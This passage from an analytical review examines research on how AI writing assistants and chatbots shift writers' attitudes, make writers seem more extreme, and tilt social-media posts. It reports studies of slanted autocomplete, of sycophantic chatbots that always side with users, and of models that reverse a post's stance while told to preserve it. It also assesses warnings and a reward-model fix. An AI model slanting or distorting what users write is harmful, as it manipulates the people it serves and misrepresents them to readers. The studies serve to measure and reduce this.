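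A shift of 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 covers about 11 percent of the scale's length, slightly more than in 2023. The favourable assistant then moved answers by 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 9 percent of its length. The effect size (d) probably grew too. If the standard deviation was about 1.2, which is common for divisive questions on a five-point scale, d would be 0.45 / 1.2 ≈ 0.38, compared with 0.22 for the favourable assistant in 2023.

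The same assumption gives a rough idea of the precision. With three groups of equal size, each would have 495 people, and the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be:

1.96 × 1.2 × √(2/495) ≈ 0.15

The true shift could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 points. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for a difference that large.

The length of the suggestions may have contributed. Agarwal and colleagues limited theirs to ten words, which is barely enough for a claim, whereas 24 words can hold a claim and a reason for it. Science News describes a participant in the second experiment who typed "In my view," without yet taking a position. The assistant suggested the rest of the sentence, which said that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

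### Reading the same arguments as a list

The static list changed people's attitudes less than the inline suggestions did. Both groups wrote an essay on the same question and saw arguments for the same side from the same model. If the arguments alone changed people's minds, and both groups took in the same number of them, their attitudes should have shifted equally.

The second condition is hard to guarantee. An assistant offers new text whenever the writer pauses, so a hesitant writer may see far more text than a fixed list contains. People can also skim a list in a few seconds, whereas a suggestion appears at the cursor, where the writer is already looking. Analysis of the 2023 logs showed that people spent a good part of their session evaluating suggestions. The group with the assistant may therefore have read more arguments, or read them more carefully.

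Other differences are inherent to inline suggestions. An inline suggestion appears while the writer is deciding what to say next, continues her own sentence, and can be added to her essay by pressing one key. It also looks like help with a sentence, whereas a list of arguments for one side looks like an attempt to persuade her. The experiment shows that inline suggestions have more influence than a list, but it can't show which differences are responsible.

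A stricter comparison would pair each reader with a writer. The reader would see the same suggestions as the writer, for the same length of time, and then write an essay alone. Any remaining difference couldn't come from the amount of text or the time spent on it.

Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, controlled the content more tightly, though they didn't study writing. They presented the same five arguments about recycling or public transport, each with a supporting fact, as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. Participants couldn't finish the chat or the game until all five facts had appeared. Participants rated the chatbot experience highest, and it made the topic seem more important to them. People who played the game thought they had learned less than people who read the essay, but they scored higher on a quiz 24 hours later.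 The format can therefore matter even when the content is the same, and people can misjudge its effect on them. However, participants set their own pace, so this study didn't hold reading time constant either.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues changed how they describe this result. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, they state that the added information does not fully explain the assistant's influence. In the later abstract, they go further and attribute part of the influence to people putting slanted views into their own writing. The comparison with a list supports the earlier wording better. It gives a reason to doubt that information is the whole explanation, but the two groups differed in much more than what they wrote.

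### People who accepted no text

In the first experiment, about 30 percent of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words. Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too, and Williams-Ceci concludes that seeing the suggestions may be enough to influence people.

Only a shift within the group that accepted nothing would support the conclusion about exposure. Dolan describes such a shift, but Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, and Science News also uses "including". An average that includes them could shift even if none of them did. If the 70 percent who accepted some text had moved by 0.64 points and the other 30 percent hadn't moved at all, the average shift would still be 0.7 × 0.64 ≈ 0.45.

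That comparison also isn't randomised, because people chose whether to accept text. In 2023, writers who disagreed with the assistant accepted the least. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing would have included more opponents of testing than the control group, and without the assistant's influence they should have ended up less favourable to the tests. This makes a shift towards the assistant's side among them harder to dismiss, unless many declined the suggestions because they already had their own arguments for testing.

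People who accept no suggestions can still borrow from them. A writer can read a suggestion, like its point, and type it in her own words, and her logged acceptance rate will still be zero. Some writers in *Reactive Writers* did something similar when they took a topic from a suggestion they had rejected. So people who accept nothing could still change their attitudes because of what they write. To separate this from the effect of reading the suggestions, the researchers could check whether the essays of people who accepted nothing were slanted, and whether attitudes shifted among those whose essays were not.

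Williams-Ceci mentions three possible mechanisms to Dolan. Two of them, cognitive dissonance and self-perception, had already come up in the 2023 experiment. The third is biased scanning, in which suggestions make one side's arguments easier to bring to mind. A writer later asked for her opinion would think of several reasons for testing and few against, and answer accordingly. Biased scanning can happen without accepting any suggestions, so it is a particularly good fit for the people who accepted none. It might also explain why the list had a weaker effect, since a suggestion arrives just as the writer is searching her memory for something to say. But Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to find the mechanism.

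### Four issues, with opinions recorded weeks earlier

The second experiment tested whether the effect extends to other issues. The researchers randomly assigned 1,097 people to write about the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking (extracting oil or gas by fracturing rock). The assistant now used GPT-4. Its suggestions leaned liberal on some topics, and they argued for abolishing the death penalty. On other topics they leaned conservative. People moved towards the assistant's position on those topics too, so the effect wasn't simply that AI-written text makes people more liberal.

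The researchers also asked for people's opinions weeks before the writing task, whereas in 2023 they had asked only after it. An answer from weeks earlier can't reflect the assistant's influence, and people are less likely to remember it and repeat it to be consistent. People with an assistant moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while the control group did not.

This weakens the objection that the 2023 result depended on a mild topic, since Americans have argued about the death penalty for decades. It doesn't show that people's views on all four issues are equally easy to influence. If participants were split evenly, each issue had about 274 people, divided among the control, assistant and warning groups.

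Roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant described its suggestions as "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Some of the others may have been unsure, so at most about a quarter rejected that description. As in 2023, the question combines two qualities, so a person who agreed may still have noticed the slant. Dolan adds that most participants denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

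### What the warnings told people

In the second experiment, some people with a slanted assistant received a warning before writing, and others learned about the slant immediately afterward. Neither group's attitudes shifted measurably less than those of people who got no warning.

Accounts of the warning's wording differ. Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that the team told people "to be careful" because the AI would be, or had been, biased. The same article describes it as a warning about misinformation. Science News compares it to ChatGPT's standard disclaimer that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

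These messages would lead a careful reader to do different things. Someone who expects mistakes might check whether the American constitution bans cruel and unusual punishment, and find that the suggestion is correct. Someone who expects a slant would have to figure out which arguments the assistant was leaving out, which is much more work, and nothing on the screen would help her.

The explanation after writing had another disadvantage. It could only work if people reconsidered an opinion they had just spent several minutes defending. Similarly, in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots steered shoppers towards certain products, and most shoppers kept their choices after learning about the persuasion. Another group saw an explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels throughout, but detected the bias with an average accuracy of only 35 percent, compared with about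 18 percent without them.

The failure of the warnings makes it less likely that people moved towards the assistant's position mainly to please the researchers. Many of those who were told about its bias would presumably have concluded that the researchers wanted them to resist it, but their attitudes still shifted.

### Could the experiment have detected a modest benefit?

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that neither warning "made any dent" in the shift. The experiment was probably too small to support such a strong claim, though it was large enough to suggest that neither warning was very effective.

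Suppose that the 1,097 people were divided equally between four groups: no assistant, an assistant without a warning, a warning before, and an explanation after. Each group would have about 274 people. Suppose also that the assistant moved unwarned people by 0.45 points and that the standard deviation was 1.2. The uncertainty in the difference between two groups is then:

standard error = 1.2 × √(2/274) ≈ 0.10 points

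The opinions recorded weeks earlier help, because they account for much of the variation between people. If earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7, the remaining standard deviation would be 1.2 × √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.86, and the standard error would fall to about 0.07. The chance of a statistically significant result would be:

| What the warning really does | Ignoring earlier opinions | Using earlier opinions |
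|---|---|---|
| Halves the shift | 59% | 87% |
| Reduces the shift by 28 percent | 23% | 41% |

The experiment had a good chance of detecting a warning that halved the shift, but would probably have missed one that reduced it by 28 percent. Combining the two warned groups would raise the chance of detecting the smaller reduction from 41 percent to only about 51 percent. A warning that removed a quarter of the influence would still be worth having if displaying it took almost no effort.

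*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning on people who were about to talk to a chatbot that would try to change their political views. Its second experiment had 1,216 people in three groups, so the groups were probably larger than those of Williams-Ceci and colleagues. The general warning reduced the change in attitudes by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, but the result just missed significance (p = 0.053). On its own, that experiment might have been published as another failed warning. But the first experiment, with 1,992 people, had found a clear benefit, and together the two gave a much more precise estimate.

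### Warnings that worked against chatbots

Across both experiments, Orchinik and Rand found that warnings reduced persuasion by 48 percent (95 percent interval 37 to 60). The general warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, a more specific warning also revealed which side the chatbot would take, but it worked about equally well (3.5 points compared with 3.2). People's general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

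This counts against the theory that warnings never work on persuasion by AI, and casts doubt on the idea that a warning works only if it states the direction of the slant.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found a smaller benefit with a more pointed message. They recruited 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it in three rounds of conversation. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT's training data was skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

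| Message before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the belief (scale from 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Biased against your party, light version | 0.93 |
| Biased against your party, strong version | 0.86 |

The strong version reduced persuasion by 28 percent (interval 16 to 40), and the second row of the power calculation is based on this figure. People who had read it wrote more and argued back more. Another group read that ChatGPT had a bias, in no particular direction, which AI companies try to correct. Both party messages reduced persuasion significantly more than this one.

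The result also shows a drawback of warnings. ChatGPT was defending the economists' consensus and had been told to remain truthful, so the people who resisted it held on to beliefs that are probably wrong. Without a warning, 34 percent completely reversed their view, compared with 22 percent after the strong warning. A good warning about a writing assistant would have to make people resist one-sided suggestions without making them reject sound ones.

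In a third study, warnings changed how people saw a chatbot but had no clear effect on its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner stayed above the chat throughout, and its stronger versions warned that the chatbot might validate people even when they were wrong. Those versions lowered trust in the chatbot (d between −0.11 and −0.18). People still felt almost as sure that they had been in the right, and the differences (d = −0.08 and −0.09) were not significant.

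The title is stronger than the data support. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to count a label as ineffective only if the results ruled out a benefit of 0.15 or more. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals for the two stronger banners extended to benefits of 0.19 and 0.20, so by their own rule the result is inconclusive, even though they had planned for about 700 people in each group. With groups of 274, a small benefit is much easier to miss.

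### Why a warning may be less useful to a writer

Williams-Ceci expected the warnings to work because similar ones have helped against misinformation. Ibrahim and colleagues note, for example, that fact-checkers' labels make people less likely to believe and share false stories. But Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024) had reported in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* that warning banners on search results may backfire.

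A warning that an assistant is slanted applies equally to all its suggestions, even though each one may be true. Unlike a fact-checker's label, which marks a particular claim as false, it doesn't show people what to reject. Writers also can't correct for the arguments the assistant leaves out unless they know what those arguments are.

She may also find it harder to resist a writing assistant than a chatbot. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot usually argued against what the participant had just said, and the people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment used the warning as a reason to argue back. An inline suggestion continues the writer's own sentence, often in the first person, so she has nobody to argue with. Once she has accepted and edited the words, the argument is her own, and distrusting the assistant gives her little reason to distrust it. This is only a hypothesis, because nobody has randomly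 assigned people to a chatbot or a writing assistant and given both groups the same warning. The difference could equally come from the wording of the warnings or the size of the experiments.

The timing of a warning may also matter. Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need the warning to appear together with the slanted suggestion. The banner in Ibrahim and colleagues' study stayed visible throughout the conversation and didn't clearly help, but people may stop noticing a banner that never changes. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people accept that such a bias exists but assume it affects others.

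In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) accepts the finding and offers the related explanation that spotting a wrong suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's idea of the problem has changed. Requarth compares the failed warnings to a 1997 experiment by Fogg and Nass, in which a computer praised people for their performance in a guessing game. Participants who knew that the praise had nothing to do with how well they had played still felt better about themselves and rated the computer as more competent than people who got neutral feedback did.

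In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), too, participants who recognised that a chatbot was politically biased were influenced about as much as those who didn't. Those who said they knew more about AI may have been influenced less, but that group had only 49 Democrats and 71 Republicans. By contrast, in a study Requarth cites, people who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance on law school admission questions and worse at judging it.

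### Changing the task instead of warning the writer

Another option is to make writers justify each decision, which would act at the moment Williams-Ceci has in mind. This helped the students studied by Tao and colleagues reject flawed suggestions, although many of the reasons they wrote were superficial. But those suggestions contained outright errors, and a writer could easily justify accepting a true argument for one side. Having to explain why the argument is good might even strengthen the effect. The requirement would also do little for people who change their minds without accepting any suggestions, unless explaining a rejection made them think of the other side.

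Naaman takes the precaution of writing down some thoughts before asking an AI for help, so that at least the original idea is Naaman's. This might weaken both self-perception and biased scanning, because writers who have already listed their reasons know their own view and have arguments in mind that the assistant didn't supply.

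## Political paragraphs drafted by AI and lightly edited

The assistants in the experiments on social media and standardised tests had instructions to favour one side. Chatbots usually have no such instructions, but their drafts can still misrepresent the people who send them. In *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT write political paragraphs for people who then edited and approved them. The researchers measured what readers inferred about the writers, but didn't test whether the writers changed their minds.

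### One opinion in three forms

The main study had 1,501 British adult writers who matched the census in age, gender and race. Each gave an opinion on three propositions, which the researchers drew at random from a pool of 100 with equal numbers from the left and the right. One proposition was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. Writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.

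One of these three inputs, chosen at random, went to one of the three models. If the model received a rating or bullet points, it wrote a paragraph of 100 to 150 words. If it received the full paragraph, its task was to "rewrite" or "improve" the text at the same length. The writers then edited the AI paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, and chose whether they would use it or their own paragraph to explain their view to someone.

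A separate group of 10,017 people read ten paragraphs each, with no mention of AI. They rated the text and its writer on 29 attributes, such as clarity and likely income, so the researchers could compare how the same person came across in her own paragraph and in the AI-assisted one. The main comparison leaves out the 16 percent of cases in which the writer preferred her own paragraph, because she presumably wouldn't have sent the AI-assisted one. Including them gave similar results.

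### Most writers changed nothing

Writers edited 23 percent of the AI paragraphs. The median edited version scored 0.96 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, so a typical edit changed a few words. Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63 percent of 4,503 cases and had no preference in about 21 percent.

Like an acceptance rate, a low editing rate doesn't show whether people read the text and agreed with it, skimmed it, or never read it. Writers' preference for the AI version is better evidence of approval, because they had already written their own paragraphs and choosing the AI's saved them no work. In 52 percent of the cases where they preferred the AI version, or a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

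But someone who had only skimmed the text could say the same, because polished prose is easy to recognise at a glance. The researchers could have checked how many writers were reading carefully by adding a sentence to some paragraphs that contradicted the writer's own rating, then counting how many writers removed it.

### How much people edit drafts at work

People also send lightly edited drafts when they have money at stake. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs. In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that wrote a cover letter from the job description with one click. Workers submitted over 75 percent of these letters within a minute of clicking, and about 5 percent after five minutes or more.

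A minute is enough to read a 150-word letter but hardly enough to revise it, so the timings rule out heavy editing in most cases, but not reading. Each job attracted about 50 bids on average, so sending many letters may have made more sense than polishing one. Workers who had written better-tailored letters before the tool existed spent longer on its drafts. Individual workers were also more likely to win the jobs for which they spent longer on the letter, although people may take more trouble over jobs that suit them.

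*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 71 people looked for faults in shopping chatbots, with an AI to draft their reports. They submitted 150 of 160 drafts without edits. One participant admitted to not having thought much about the content, which is about the closest anyone in these studies came to saying they had accepted text without reading it.

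Unedited text can also come from people who are paying attention. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes six security analysts who used an AI agent to investigate possible cyberattacks and draft reports on them. They filed 35 of 108 drafts word for word and discarded ten. In another 34 cases, they deleted the agent's recommended action and filed a report recommending none, but kept nearly all the rest. They used at least some of the agent's text in 91 percent of the reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67 percent, so measuring only the share of text they kept would overestimate how much they agreed.

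At the opposite extreme, *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a professional who worked from an AI draft of a form with 44 answers. The median answer kept 1.2 percent of the draft, and none kept more than half. The professional rejected every answer about prices because the system had left a placeholder there for a human decision. Most of the clinicians who received drafted replies to patients also wrote their own or changed the draft heavily.

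Knowing the subject or the genre well seems to make people edit more. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), an experiment on scientific abstracts, found that people changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-written abstracts than in human-written ones, but those with doctorates changed the AI-written ones more. The 23 percent that Röttger and colleagues found is probably typical of short texts that carry no consequences for the writer, and they expect people to edit more when being misrepresented could harm them.

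### More confident, more educated and more alike

AI assistance changed readers' impressions on all 29 attributes. The table shows some of them, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Readers' impression | Average change with AI |
|---|---|
| Text is informative | +22.7 |
| Writer is optimistic | +9.5 |
| Text is clear | +9.0 |
| Writer is confident | +7.4 |
| Writer is friendly | +4.5 |
| Writer's political opinion is extreme | +4.3 |
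| Writer is angry | −3.2 |

With about 100,000 sets of ratings, even trivial differences are statistically significant. For example, writers also seemed less open to changing their views, but by only 0.7 points. Ratings of confidence changed by 7.4 points. Their standard deviation was 24.1 for unassisted paragraphs and 20.5 for assisted ones, so the effect size (d) is about 7.4 / 22.4 ≈ 0.33. If ratings of extremity varied about as much, their change of 4.3 points would be a d of roughly 0.19, which is small by convention.

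The effect on apparent education was much bigger. The odds that readers would place a writer above any given level of education were 5.3 times as high with AI. If half of the unassisted writers seemed to have a degree, about 84 percent of the assisted ones would. Assisted writers also seemed richer and more likely to be native English speakers. They seemed slightly more likely to be white, with odds 1.1 times as high, which would raise 50 percent to 52.

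Readers also found the writers more alike, and their ratings varied significantly less on 22 of the 29 attributes. The standard deviation for confidence fell by 15 percent, making hesitant and confident writers harder to tell apart. Some of this may come from the scale, because ratings have less room to vary as they move towards the top.

The choice of model made little difference. On the 20 attributes rated from 0 to 100, paragraphs by each of the three models shifted readers' ratings by an average of 8.3 or 8.4 points, ignoring direction.

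### Bullet points help less than one might expect

As one would expect, the paragraphs that models wrote from only a rating changed readers' impressions the most. What is surprising is how little the bullet points helped:

| What the model received | Average change across the 20 scales |
|---|---|
| A rating from 0 to 100 | 10.2 points |
| Bullet points | 9.8 points |
| A full paragraph to "improve" | 5.9 points |
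| A full paragraph to "rewrite" | 4.5 points |

Bullet points, which convey a person's reasons but little of her tone and few of her doubts, led to the largest increase in how extreme opinions appeared. This may be because the researchers asked for the key reasons behind an opinion and didn't give the model the person's rating. A woman who rates her agreement at 60 might list two reasons in favour and leave out her reservations. The model would then argue for both reasons as if she were sure of them.

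A model changes less when it is given a finished text, but it can still alter the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written before ChatGPT existed. One student argued that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready. A Claude model told to correct only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and it deleted "perhaps". The new sentence is fluent and uses nearly the same words, so a student checking it for mistakes could easily miss that its reasoning had been reversed.

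Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment that seems to contradict the finding on extremity. They asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. About half of those 55 had the model write much of their essay. The share of essays that an AI model classified as neutral was 69 percent higher among these heavy users than among people who had no access.

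Access to the model was random, but people chose how much to rely on it, and those without a strong opinion may have relied on it more. Even if the model did cause the neutrality, the two results are compatible. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model some evidence of the writer's position, whereas a person who simply asks for an essay about money and happiness gives it none. A model may argue for the writer's side when it has such evidence and otherwise cover both sides.

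The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people without access found theirs, yet they were about as satisfied with them. So people can notice that a text doesn't sound like them and still approve it. If enough people do this, the changes could affect more than the individual writers. A study publicised by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) argues that AI-edited posts can steer collective opinion.

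### Disclaimers changed neither editing nor preference

Röttger and colleagues asked their writers to rate, from 0 to 100, how acceptable it would be for AI to change how they seemed to readers. Seeming clearer averaged 81, and seeming more politically extreme averaged 35. About 69 percent objected to AI making them seem more extreme, and 45 percent objected to it making them seem more moderate. Yet most of them approved the kind of paragraph that made writers seem more extreme.

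The writers may not have known about this effect, or they may have accepted it in exchange for clearer prose. To find out which, the researchers recruited another 669 writers and showed some of them a pop-up disclaimer, which they had to acknowledge before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two paragraphs. The disclaimer described changes that writers tend to dislike (such as seeming more extreme), changes they tend to like (such as seeming clearer), or both.

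Without a disclaimer, writers edited 23.1 percent of the paragraphs and preferred the AI version 57.8 percent of the time. None of the disclaimers changed either figure significantly. If the four groups were equal in size, each handled about 500 paragraphs, and the margin of error for a difference in editing rates was at least 5 percentage points. The study could therefore have missed an increase from 23 to 27 percent, but it would probably have detected a doubling.

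The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers prefer AI text, but they have shown this only for ignorance of AI's general tendency to make opinions seem more extreme. A writer who has read about this tendency still doesn't know whether AI has done so in the paragraph in front of her, or by how much. General warnings about slanted assistants have the same weakness. Readers also didn't rate the paragraphs from this study, so it can't show whether writers who saw a disclaimer made better edits, even if they didn't make more.

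### Choosing the draft that misrepresents the writer least

The researchers next tried changing the AI's drafts, with 769 new writers and 2,543 readers. All the models received bullet points, the input that had increased extremity the most. Without any remedy, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme.

The simplest remedy was a 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's stance. With it, the increase was 6.2 points. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the instruction may have helped a little or not at all.

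A more elaborate method worked better. It relies on reward models, which predict how people would rate a text. The researchers built two of them by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the readers' ratings from the main study:

1. The first reward model reads a paragraph and predicts the stance that readers will see in it, from 0 to 100.
2. The second reads the writer's bullet points and predicts the stance that readers would have seen in a paragraph she wrote herself. In ordinary use she wouldn't have written one, so the software has to estimate it.
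3. The chatbot writes several candidate paragraphs from the bullet points.
4. For each candidate, the software calculates how much more extreme it is than the writer's own text would be. Extremity is the distance from 50, the neutral midpoint:

δ = |predicted stance of the candidate − 50| − |predicted stance of the writer's own text − 50|

5. The software multiplies the size of δ by 0.688 if the candidate is too extreme, and by 0.448 if it is too moderate. These weights are the shares of writers who objected to each kind of change. The writer sees the candidate with the lowest result.

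Suppose the second reward model predicts that a writer's own paragraph would come across as 70, which is 20 points from neutral. The chatbot produces three candidates:

| Candidate's predicted stance | δ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 82 | +12 | 8.3 |
| 73 | +3 | 2.1 |
| 66 | −4 | 1.8 |

The software picks the third, even though the second is closer to 70, because more writers mind seeming too extreme.

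The formula doesn't account for which side a paragraph takes. A candidate at 30 is also 20 points from neutral, so it would get a perfect score even if it argued against the writer's position. This is unlikely to happen often, since the chatbot has the writer's reasons, but a commercial version would need to check for it.

The method reduced the average increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, a drop of 54.6 percent when calculated before rounding. On data it had not seen, the second reward model was wrong by an average of 9.3 points, more than the effect it was helping to correct, so it must have picked a worse candidate for some writers.

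Writers preferred the new AI paragraphs to their own in 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent. AI normally makes writers seem more confident and produces paragraphs that readers find clearer, but with the less extreme paragraphs both gains shrank by about 27 percent. Readers tend to see confidence, clarity and extremity in the same paragraphs (the correlation between extremity and confidence was 0.60), so selecting against one reduces the others.

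The trade-off may be milder than these figures suggest. Besides choosing among candidate paragraphs, the method required the chatbot to write several instead of one, which may have lowered their quality. Showing some writers a randomly chosen candidate would help measure how much of the drop in preference came from this. The researchers could also have used a third reward model to favour clear paragraphs among those that preserved the writer's stance.

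The reward models might also improve the disclaimers by making them specific to each writer's paragraph, which the pop-ups weren't. If a writer rated her own agreement at 70, for example, software could show her that readers will probably place her paragraph at 82, and let her decide whether to tone it down.

### Readers trusted AI-assisted writers more

Röttger and colleagues then tested whether these impressions affect what readers do. In a trust game, they gave 802 readers 20 pence each and measured trust by how much each reader sent to the writer of a paragraph. The researchers told readers that the writer would get three times that amount and could return some of it. A reader who sent 10 pence would end up with 25 pence if the writer returned half of the tripled sum, but only 10 if the writer returned nothing.

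Readers sent 1.56 pence more to AI-assisted writers. In a second study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with propositions before and after reading a paragraph about each. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the paragraph's position than human-written ones did.

Both effects were larger when AI had changed readers' impressions more:

| Change in readers' impressions | Extra money sent | Extra persuasion |
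|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.58 pence | No significant difference |
| Large | 2.49 pence | 2.87 points |

The researchers conclude that the change in impressions causes the extra trust and persuasion, but they can't establish this because they didn't randomly assign how much AI changed each paragraph. Their measure of change also averages all 20 scales, including clarity and informativeness, which AI can improve most when the original is poor, so the bottom row probably contains many of the weakest human paragraphs. Readers may have trusted and believed clear, informative text more than vague text, whether or not it misrepresented its writer.

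Readers may also react differently if they know that AI might be involved. In the three experiments of *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), people who suspected a freelance writer of using AI rated the writer's work lower and were less willing to hire them, though poor writing may itself have raised suspicion. Cui and colleagues found that employers on Freelancer.com adapted after the cover-letter tool launched, even though they couldn't see who had used it. The correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether its writer got a reply fell by 52 percent, and employers relied more on workers' past ratings. The advantage AI gives a writer may therefore shrink as more people use it, and people who write their own letters may also benefit less from writing them well.

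### Distortion, or better expression?

Röttger and colleagues call these changes "distortions" because they compare the AI text with the paragraph each writer produced alone. But that paragraph is an imperfect record of the writer's opinion. Someone who strongly supports a policy may write about it flatly because she is tired or seldom writes, and readers will think her support is lukewarm. If an AI draft makes her sound as committed as she is, the researchers count the change as a distortion. Many people have long asked a friend or an editor for this kind of help. After writing their own paragraphs, the writers often thought the AI text expressed their opinions better.

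Some people may also have good reason to welcome a false impression. For example, a writer might be glad if readers judged her argument without noticing that English isn't her first language.

Most writers preferred the AI paragraph even when the model had received only a rating. This is the strongest evidence against the kinder interpretation, because the model had no information about their reasons and so couldn't have expressed them better. They may have recognised common arguments they agreed with, and so found the paragraph acceptable even if it wasn't what they meant. The writers in *Reactive Writers* likewise recognised and agreed with points they hadn't planned to make, and accepted them.

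Readers also found the writers more alike, whereas we would expect the differences between people to become clearer if AI were bringing out what each person really thought.

The answer probably depends on the attribute. Making a paragraph clearer or more informative usually helps a writer say what she means, if she agrees with the added information. Making her seem more extreme is harder to defend, since most writers said they didn't want that. Researchers could test this directly by showing writers where readers had placed each of their two paragraphs on the scale from 0 to 100 and asking which placement was more accurate.

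## Small edits repeated across a social network

If AI makes writers seem more extreme, as Röttger and colleagues found, supporters of a policy sound keener and opponents sound more hostile. When both groups shift equally far, the average post stays the same. An editing tool that moved both groups in the same direction would change the average. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured whether language models edit posts in this way, then used a mathematical model to estimate what would happen if many members of a social network used the same editor. They measured changes in text, not in real people's opinions.

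### Scoring a post from 0 to 1

The researchers used two collections of human writing that together covered 13 contested topics. One contained single sentences from websites, on subjects such as gun control and the death penalty. The other contained posts from Twitter (now X), on subjects such as feminism, atheism and Donald Trump. Each text came labeled with its stance.

Nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) turned the sentences into posts or improved the existing posts, under a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning. The researchers worded each request in three ways and collected five answers to each. One wording was a request for a "more engaging" post, which arguably encourages stronger language.

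To score a text, five programs each converted it into a list of numbers, much as in the study of Indian and American essays. Each list was then compared with the average list for texts in favour and the average list for texts against. A score near 1 means the text resembles those in favour, and a score near 0 means it resembles those against. The researchers averaged the five scores, giving more weight to the more accurate programs. The combined score was on the correct side of 0.5 for about 90 percent of the website sentences and 87 percent of the tweets.

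The bias of an edit is the new score minus the old one. For instance, a tweet with the hashtag "#feminist" joked that wanting to make the world better "makes me ugly", and it scored 0.70. Llama 3.1 8B changed the ending to "unapologetically beautiful", which raised the score to 0.97, a bias of about 0.26.

These scores measure how confidently the programs classify a text as in favour, not how strongly its writer feels. A mild but clear endorsement can score higher than a passionate but sarcastic one. Editing tends to make posts clearer, which alone should push scores away from 0.5 in both directions. The researchers sampled equal numbers of posts for and against each topic, as far as the data allowed, so the upward and downward shifts should roughly cancel out.

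### Which way the edits moved posts

Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, significantly shifted posts on all six Twitter topics. It moved them towards support for abortion rights, feminism, action on climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. The other models showed similar patterns, although a few combinations of model and topic had no significant shift. The models also moved website sentences against the death penalty, according to the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* (2026).

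The main analysis left out edits that moved a post to the opposite side of 0.5, because users would be unlikely to publish them. These reversals indicate how lopsided the editing was. The table shows the percentage of posts that each of two models reversed. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only proprietary model in the study.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | Gemma 3 12B: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against |
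|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Gun control | 31.6 | 0.2 | 20.8 | 0.6 |
| Abortion (tweets) | 16.6 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Donald Trump | 7.7 | 7.9 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Death penalty | 0.3 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.2 |
| Atheism | 1.3 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 1.5 |

Some reversals are obvious. Llama 3.1 8B turned a post with the hashtag "#AbortionIsMurder" into one with "#ProChoice". A writer might publish that edit without reading it, but probably wouldn't after reading it.

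On feminism, the four models that reason before answering reversed 17 to 36 percent of the opposing posts, compared with 42 to 61 percent for the other five. But reasoning first doesn't reliably prevent reversals. On gun control, gpt-oss-20b, which also reasons first, had the highest reversal rate (37 percent).

The researchers also asked each model for a statement on each topic and scored it in the same way. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and its editing bias was 0.41, so one accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation in the other. Asking a chatbot for its opinion is therefore a poor way to predict how it will edit other people's posts. On atheism, for example, the models' own statements were favourable, but their edits tended to move posts against it.

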